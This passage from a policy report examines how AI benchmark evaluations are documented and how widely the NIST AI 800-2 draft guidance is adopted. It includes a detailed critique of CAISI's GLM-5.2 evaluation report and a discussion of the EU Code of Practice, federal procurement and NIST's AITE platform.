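Writing a thorough report takes time that developers may not have. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies produce these reports on tight commercial schedules, often with several teams contributing. Reuel and colleagues add that evaluators have not widely adopted documentation they must fill in by hand.

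This objection is weak for settings. The test software already has the temperature and the token limit, and Every Eval Ever has converters that copy them from the logs of three common frameworks, including Inspect. Other items on the checklists are expensive, such as scores from human experts or a comparison between the LLM judge and people, but most of that expense comes from doing the work rather than reporting it. An evaluator who never checked the judge can say so in one sentence, and readers will rightly trust the score less.

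Reviewing transcripts for private data before disclosing them takes work, and a large agent evaluation could require a lot of it. Publishing a random sample would reduce that work. ISED also wants expectations to be proportionate to the system's risks, so the shop can reasonably disclose much less than a developer that claims its model can't help anyone make a weapon.

Another objection, that openness spreads the test items, applies to some disclosures much more than to others. An evaluator can publish the result for "question 17" without its text, and other groups with access to the same questions can still make paired comparisons. Transcripts are harder to release because they contain the questions and often the answers. One option is to release them only for items the evaluator is ready to retire.

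If an evaluator publishes the exact prompt and grading rules, developers may also train their models to suit them without improving the models' knowledge of science. The worry is realistic, since McCaslin and colleagues cite research showing that companies have tried several variants of a model to do well on particular benchmarks. But hiding the protocol is a poor defence. Developers run many of these tests themselves and can experiment until they find what works, while outside readers can't interpret the score without it. ISED argues instead that evaluation methods have to change faster than developers can adapt to them.

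For the science benchmark, the evaluator could publish the full protocol, keep half the questions secret and rewrite some of them each year without the four options. If a new model gains ten points over an older one on the old format and none on the rewritten questions, it has probably learned the format. Scores on the two formats aren't comparable, so the evaluator would have to run the older model on the rewritten questions too and compare the gains.

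A developer can misuse the arguments for secrecy to protect a weak test from criticism. Some tests are too dangerous to publish, but outsiders can't tell from the report whether that is the real reason for withholding one. The independent statement that STREAM recommends should therefore describe what the reviewers examined and any faults they found.

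## How organisations use the guidance

A vendor that publishes a benchmark score could add that it followed the NIST practices, but this may not mean that anyone carried them out and can prove it. If it did, the claim would save a buyer a lot of reading. An organisation can cite a guide, build its own guidance on it, state that a particular evaluation followed it, or require others to follow it by contract or law. Citing a guide or building on it shows only that people have read it and think well of it.

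### Who has adopted the guides

Canada's innovation department, ISED, cites both guides in its post on what evaluators should share, and writes that its proposals "are consistent with those discussions". ISED is agreeing with the advice, not promising to run tests that way. The Princeton researchers' *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* calls the NIST draft's three-stage structure "well-designed" but asks for changes to most of its nine practices. The project mentioned earlier, on proving that criteria came before results, cites the draft to support its approach.

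The clearest case of one guide building on another comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The Network names NIST AI 800-2 as the main document its guide builds on, and the guide borrows design principles from it and links to it repeatedly. However, the Network worked from a draft. If NIST changes a practice in the final version, the Network's guide will keep the old one until someone revises it.

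Australia, Singapore and the UK have each published the Network guide. The Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) says that Australia contributed through its AI Safety Institute and that the guidance "aims to help third-party evaluators". UK AISI expects agreement among the institutes to "enhance comparability between evaluations". Both bodies describe what they hope others will do, and neither commits to following the guide in its own tests. Because all three countries belong to the Network, their publishing the guide is weaker evidence of uptake than adoption by a non-member would be.

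Readers would expect a report on an evaluation to say if the evaluation followed a guide, and CAISI, the centre that wrote the NIST draft, would be a likely source of such a statement. However, neither its May evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model with downloadable weights (CAISI, 2026), nor its July *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (CAISI, 2026) names the draft. The centre may still have followed its own advice. NIST based the practices on the centre's experience, so the centre's reports should reflect them whether or not anyone consulted the draft. To check, readers have to compare the reports with the draft themselves.

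Following the guidance is voluntary in all the cases above. The European code and the US procurement agreement discussed below come closest to making it mandatory, but neither requires an evaluator to follow one of these guides.

### CAISI's GLM-5.2 report compared with the NIST practices

The Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on 16 June 2026. CAISI concluded that it was probably the most capable open-weight model at the time, similar to OpenAI's GPT-5.2 overall and to Anthropic's Opus 4.6 in cybersecurity. The table compares CAISI's report with the nine practices.

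| NIST practice | What CAISI disclosed | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| 1.1 Objectives | It wanted to assess capabilities, security and safeguards, and compare them with those of earlier US and Chinese models | The decision that the results should inform |
| 1.2 Benchmarks | The source, content and metric of each benchmark, and usually whether it is public | Why it chose these benchmarks; contamination checks on the public ones |
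| 2.1 Protocol | Numerical precision, safeguards, scaffold, token budgets and the full mathematics prompt | The temperature and other values (it names only "developer-recommended settings"); trials per item; internet access |
| 2.2 Code | Its use of the Inspect framework, including a rewritten version of one benchmark | The code and software versions |
| 2.3 Running and tracking | Where it ran each model, and on which processors for GLM-5.2 | Dates of the runs; exact versions of the models it reached through cloud services |
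| 2.4 Debugging | It reproduced Z.ai's own results on two benchmarks | The scores it compared; any search of transcripts for cheating |
| 3.1 Statistics | Standard errors, 95% intervals for the combined ratings, and the model behind the ratings | How it treated repeated trials |
| 3.2 Sharing data | Average scores | Item-level results and transcripts |
| 3.3 Qualified claims | Words such as "probably", and warnings about safeguards and serving | Numerical scores for the two models in its headline comparisons |

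The best part of CAISI's report on GLM-5.2 is its account of the setup. CAISI ran a compressed 8-bit version of the model on its own servers because Z.ai appears to serve that version to its users. To reduce refusals, it ran the capability tests on versions of the leading US models without their system-level safeguards, but it used the public versions for the safeguard tests. CAISI also warns that its scores on SWE-bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of differences in prompts, scaffolds and budgets.

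CAISI sets its budgets in weighted tokens. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each unique input token counts as 0.23, and every input token, including repeats, adds another 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads 500,000 unique ones, but its input totals 10 million tokens because each step resends the conversation. It has used 200,000 + 115,000 + 200,000 = 515,000 weighted tokens, just over the limit for SWE-bench Verified. A reader who didn't know the weights might think the agent had stopped after half a million tokens, when it had processed more than 10 million.

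#### Repeated trials and standard errors

CAISI doesn't give the number of trials for its capability benchmarks, but readers can work it out for some of them. GLM-5.2 scored 91.4% on GPQA-Diamond, which is 181 of 198 questions. The other four models' scores also correspond to whole numbers of questions, and all the published errors match the basic formula for 198 items. Each model therefore seems to have answered each question once.

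The mathematics tests look different. PUMaC 2024 has 55 problems, and GLM-5.2's score of 95.5% would be 52.5 of them. It does match 210 right answers out of 220, or four trials per problem, as do the other models' scores. The published standard error is 1.4 points, and

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.955 \times 0.045}{220}} \approx 0.014$$

This suggests that CAISI treated 220 answers to 55 problems as answers to 220 separate problems, the mistake described in the section on uncertainty. If the ten wrong answers came from ten different problems, the standard error for similar problems would be about 1.3 points, so the mistake would do no harm. If they came from only three problems, the standard error could be 2.7 points. Results for each problem would show which case is closer. CAISI also doesn't say whether its error describes benchmark accuracy or generalized accuracy, as Keller and colleagues define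 them.

Two other error figures in the table are oddly large. On SMT 2025, a set of 58 mathematics problems, Anthropic's Mythos Preview scored 95.0% with an error of 3.5 points, while the other models' errors were between 0.7 and 1.3 points. Its figures match 38 right answers out of 40, whereas the other models' figures match 232 answers each. DeepSeek V4 Pro's figures on SWE-bench Verified match a run of 250 tasks instead of 489. CAISI may have had good reasons for shorter runs, but it doesn't mark these two scores as estimates from a subset, as it does with another DeepSeek score. It also reports GPT-5.5's perfect score on the 30 problems of OTIS AIME 2025 as "100.0 ± 0.0", although a perfect score on so few problems leaves plenty of uncertainty about how the model would do on similar ones.

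#### Comparisons that readers cannot check

For the mathematics tests, CAISI used a prompt from Z.ai and found that scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. CAISI doesn't say whether the other models got the same prompt. After rounding, the mathematics scores for GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro match those CAISI published in May, weeks before Z.ai released GLM-5.2, so CAISI probably reused its earlier results, from runs without that prompt.

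Giving a model the prompt its developer recommends is a reasonable way to bring out its ability. But on all three tests, GLM-5.2 would rank last of the five models if its score were 5 points lower. The other models scored at least 95%, so a better prompt couldn't have raised their scores much. A sentence on which prompt each model received would have shown whether the models were prompted differently.

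The headline comparisons are harder to check because CAISI's table of results has no column for GPT-5.2 or Opus 4.6. The May publication gives some of Opus 4.6's scores, including 60% on PortBench, a private test of translating programs between programming languages. GLM-5.2 scored 41.7% on PortBench, with an error of 4.5 points, which supports CAISI's remark that it is significantly weaker than Opus 4.6 on that test.

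The comparison with GPT-5.2 uses a combined rating. Like the mixed model described earlier, the rating method gives each AI model an ability and each task a difficulty, and the gap between them determines the odds of success. CAISI converts the abilities to a scale on which a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. In May, Opus 4.6 was rated 999 and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800, so Opus should solve a task about 76% of the time if DeepSeek solves it half the time.

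The rating also relies on the same assumption as the simple mixed model, that the same tasks are hard for every AI model. GLM-5.2's results give some reason to doubt this, since it resembled a December 2025 model overall but a February 2026 one in cybersecurity. CAISI sensibly calculates a separate cybersecurity rating, but the overall rating still depends on the mix of tests. In May, that mix included ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 46% and GPT-5.5 scored 79%. The July list omits it without explanation. CAISI stated in May that it had committed to its benchmarks in advance and had not selected them by their results, but the July report has no such statement. The change may have a practical cause, but dropping a test on which a leading Chinese model had done badly could make the gap between the US and China look smaller.

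Even the meaning of a score is sometimes unclear. The May publication describes the SWE-bench Verified result as the percentage of tasks solved, and the July report describes it as the percentage of relevant test cases passed, yet models that appear in both have the same scores. An agent that passed nine of ten tests on every task would score 0% by the first definition and 90% by the second. The scores correspond to whole numbers of tasks, so the first definition is probably right.

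CAISI still discloses far more about its setup than was disclosed for most of the public results that Reuel and colleagues examined. In May it promised a fuller account of its methods, which could fill several of the gaps. Its disclosure is weakest on statistics and data sharing, which outsiders need in order to check the rest.

### The EU Code of Practice

Some organisations have more power than NIST over what evaluators do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet their legal obligations under the AI Act. According to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, Appendix 3 of the Code's Safety and Security chapter requires model evaluations to demonstrate internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. Internal validity means that a result is caused by what the evaluator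 says caused it. For example, an evaluation has poor internal validity if a model scores badly because the grader can't read bold letters.

The Code is older than both guides, so it could not have required either of them. A developer could use their practices to gather the evidence it asks for:

- For internal validity, the developer could show the faults found while debugging, the corrections and a comparison of the grader with people.
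- For external validity, it could show how the prompts, tools and safeguards in the test match those in real use.
- For reproducibility, it could give another team the code, settings and saved responses, and report whether the team got the same score.

The Network doesn't claim that following its guide satisfies the Code. Such a claim would be hard to support, because the guide leaves out red-teaming and most advice on agents, and both matter for the severe risks that the chapter addresses. The Code requires qualities instead of a procedure, so methods can improve without a change to the Code. But two developers can then offer very different evidence for the same quality, and how strict the requirement is depends on who reviews that evidence.

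### Federal procurement in the United States

On 18 March 2026, CAISI (2026) announced a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for US federal agencies. The agreement covers USAi, a platform where agencies can try out and buy AI tools. CAISI will help develop methods for evaluating performance, security and functionality in agency staff's actual work. MeriTalk reports that CAISI will also select and interpret benchmarks and carry out hands-on testing. GSA wants clearer and more consistent tests before agencies use a system.

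The two agencies also plan guidelines for assessments before deployment and tools for measuring performance afterwards. The announcement, made while the draft of NIST AI 800-2 was still open for comment, doesn't mention that document, although it would be an obvious starting point for the guidelines. The announcement also places no duty on vendors.

Procurement could become the quickest way to make the guidance binding, because a buyer can put conditions in a contract without waiting for a new law. An agency could require the vendor to name the benchmark version, hand over item-level results and settings, and let the agency rerun a sample. A clause that only required the vendor to follow best practice would be much easier to agree on but nearly impossible to enforce.

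### The planned ISO/IEC testing standard

NIST's *Proposed Zero Draft for a Standard on AI Testing* (2025) describes a plan for an international standard, which would carry weight with buyers and regulators in many countries. NIST would write a preliminary text, called a zero draft, with public input and submit it to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the US in international work on AI standards. If INCITS/AI proposes the text and the joint AI subcommittee of the standards bodies ISO and IEC accepts it, members would negotiate the final wording. NIST expects to have no more influence at that stage than a typical contributor.

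The result would probably include little about how to run a benchmark. NIST wants a high-level framework for choosing methods because it thinks the field is changing too fast for a detailed technical standard. The outline defines testing as measuring specified characteristics by a repeatable procedure, and treats it as one of many evaluation methods. Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, and validation checks whether it meets the needs of a particular use. The furniture shop's supplier could verify that its assistant answers within two seconds, as the contract requires, and the shop could still find during validation that the answers don't help its customers.

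Those distinctions are useful, but an evaluator could satisfy this kind of framework and still run only 50 questions, once, with a faulty grader. The NIST draft has the opposite weakness, since its advice is detailed but not binding.

### AITE and the standard test

Another approach is to give every model the same test instead of asking every evaluator to follow the same procedure. NIST launched AITE (AI Technology Evaluation) in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that AITE will use exclusive data to grade models in selected areas, and PYMNTS describes the evaluations as standardised and independent. NIST began evaluating technology in the late 1960s with automated fingerprint identification and, by its own count, has since run hundreds of evaluations covering thousands of systems.

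Two careful evaluators can follow the same guide and still choose different questions, prompts and token budgets. A central test removes most of these differences and stops vendors from picking the benchmark that suits them. It also means buyers don't have to trust a vendor's account of its own methods.

However, if 5% of a central test's answer key is wrong, every participant's score is affected, and outsiders can't find the errors because the test items are secret. NIST must also decide how much reasoning effort and which tools to allow, and any choice will suit some models better than others. The guides' advice on protocols and graders therefore applies to AITE too.

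A shared test also can't cover every use. NIST's TEVV-Athlon framework uses custom assessments instead, but their results are hard to compare. The furniture shop could reasonably use both. It might rule out a weak model from an AITE result in a relevant area, then test the others on its own messages to see which handles refunds properly.

### Whether adopting a guide improves evaluations

Earlier sections gave evidence for particular practices, such as reading transcripts or checking an LLM judge against people. That evidence doesn't show that giving people a guide makes them adopt these practices or do them well. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report written for NIST, Lane (2026) found no "formal or shared method" for measuring how the development of standards affects innovation and trust. Lane is concerned with formal standards, but there is no such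 method for voluntary guides either.

She proposes starting with a theory of change, a chain from what people put into a standard to its outputs, outcomes and goals. For a benchmark guide, the output is the document, an early outcome might be that evaluators find more faults, and the goal is better decisions about AI. The known cases of adoption show organisations publishing and citing the guides, but provide no evidence about outcomes or goals.

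In CAISI's evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, the choice of benchmarks changed the conclusion. The model looked about as capable as US models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, but it resembled one released eight months earlier on the suite CAISI had fixed in advance, which included private tests. CAISI was already evaluating models before it wrote the draft guidance, so its approach can't be attributed to the draft. Fixing a suite in advance also doesn't prove that it is the fairer of the two, since a suite can favour one side from the start.

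Lane wants anyone assessing a standard to measure conditions beforehand and find a comparison group, so that they don't credit the standard with changes that would have happened anyway. Researchers could do this fairly easily by using public records of results to see whether evaluators who name a guide disclose more settings than those who don't. But careful evaluators are probably more likely to name a guide, and software such as Inspect increasingly saves the settings for everyone.

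A randomised trial would be more convincing. Researchers could ask many teams to evaluate the same model with the same benchmark, give half of them the guide, and plant a fault such as a grader that rejects letters in bold. If 40% of teams found the fault without the guide and 60% with it, the researchers would need about 95 teams in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Lane warns that randomised trials can be extremely expensive. Planting several faults would reduce the number of teams needed, and students could take part, although their results might not hold for professionals. Researchers could also compare the spread of scores in the two groups to test UK AISI's expectation that shared practices make evaluations more comparable.

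### "Followed the guide" as a label

Until someone does such a study, citing a guide in a report is weak evidence of quality. The wording of the NIST draft makes that evidence weaker still. The *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* quotes Practice 3.2 as advising evaluators to "consider reporting" item-level results. A vendor could briefly consider this, decide against it and truthfully claim to have followed the practice. "Consider" suits a voluntary document whose readers have very different budgets and risks, but a claim to have followed such advice gives outsiders little assurance.

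NIST's draft on public documentation, by Amironesei and Dunietz, handles this better because it separates requirements, marked by "shall", from recommendations, marked by "should". Using the document is voluntary, but a claim to conform to it is valid only if the organisation meets the requirements. A future version of the benchmark practices could do the same with a few easy requirements, such as stating the number of trials and the exact model version. A long list would probably do harm, because evaluators would spend their time on paperwork and small organisations would give up.

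Evaluators can make claims that others can check even before a new version comes out. The shop's supplier could write that it used the January 2026 draft, followed practices 1.1 to 3.1, and followed 3.2 only in part, because it published item-level results but withheld transcripts containing customers' names. It could link each of these claims to the file that proves it.

The shop could then ask for 50 randomly chosen responses with their grades, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary, and have its staff regrade them, which would take an afternoon. If 5% of the supplier's grades were wrong, the sample would have a 92% chance of including at least one error.
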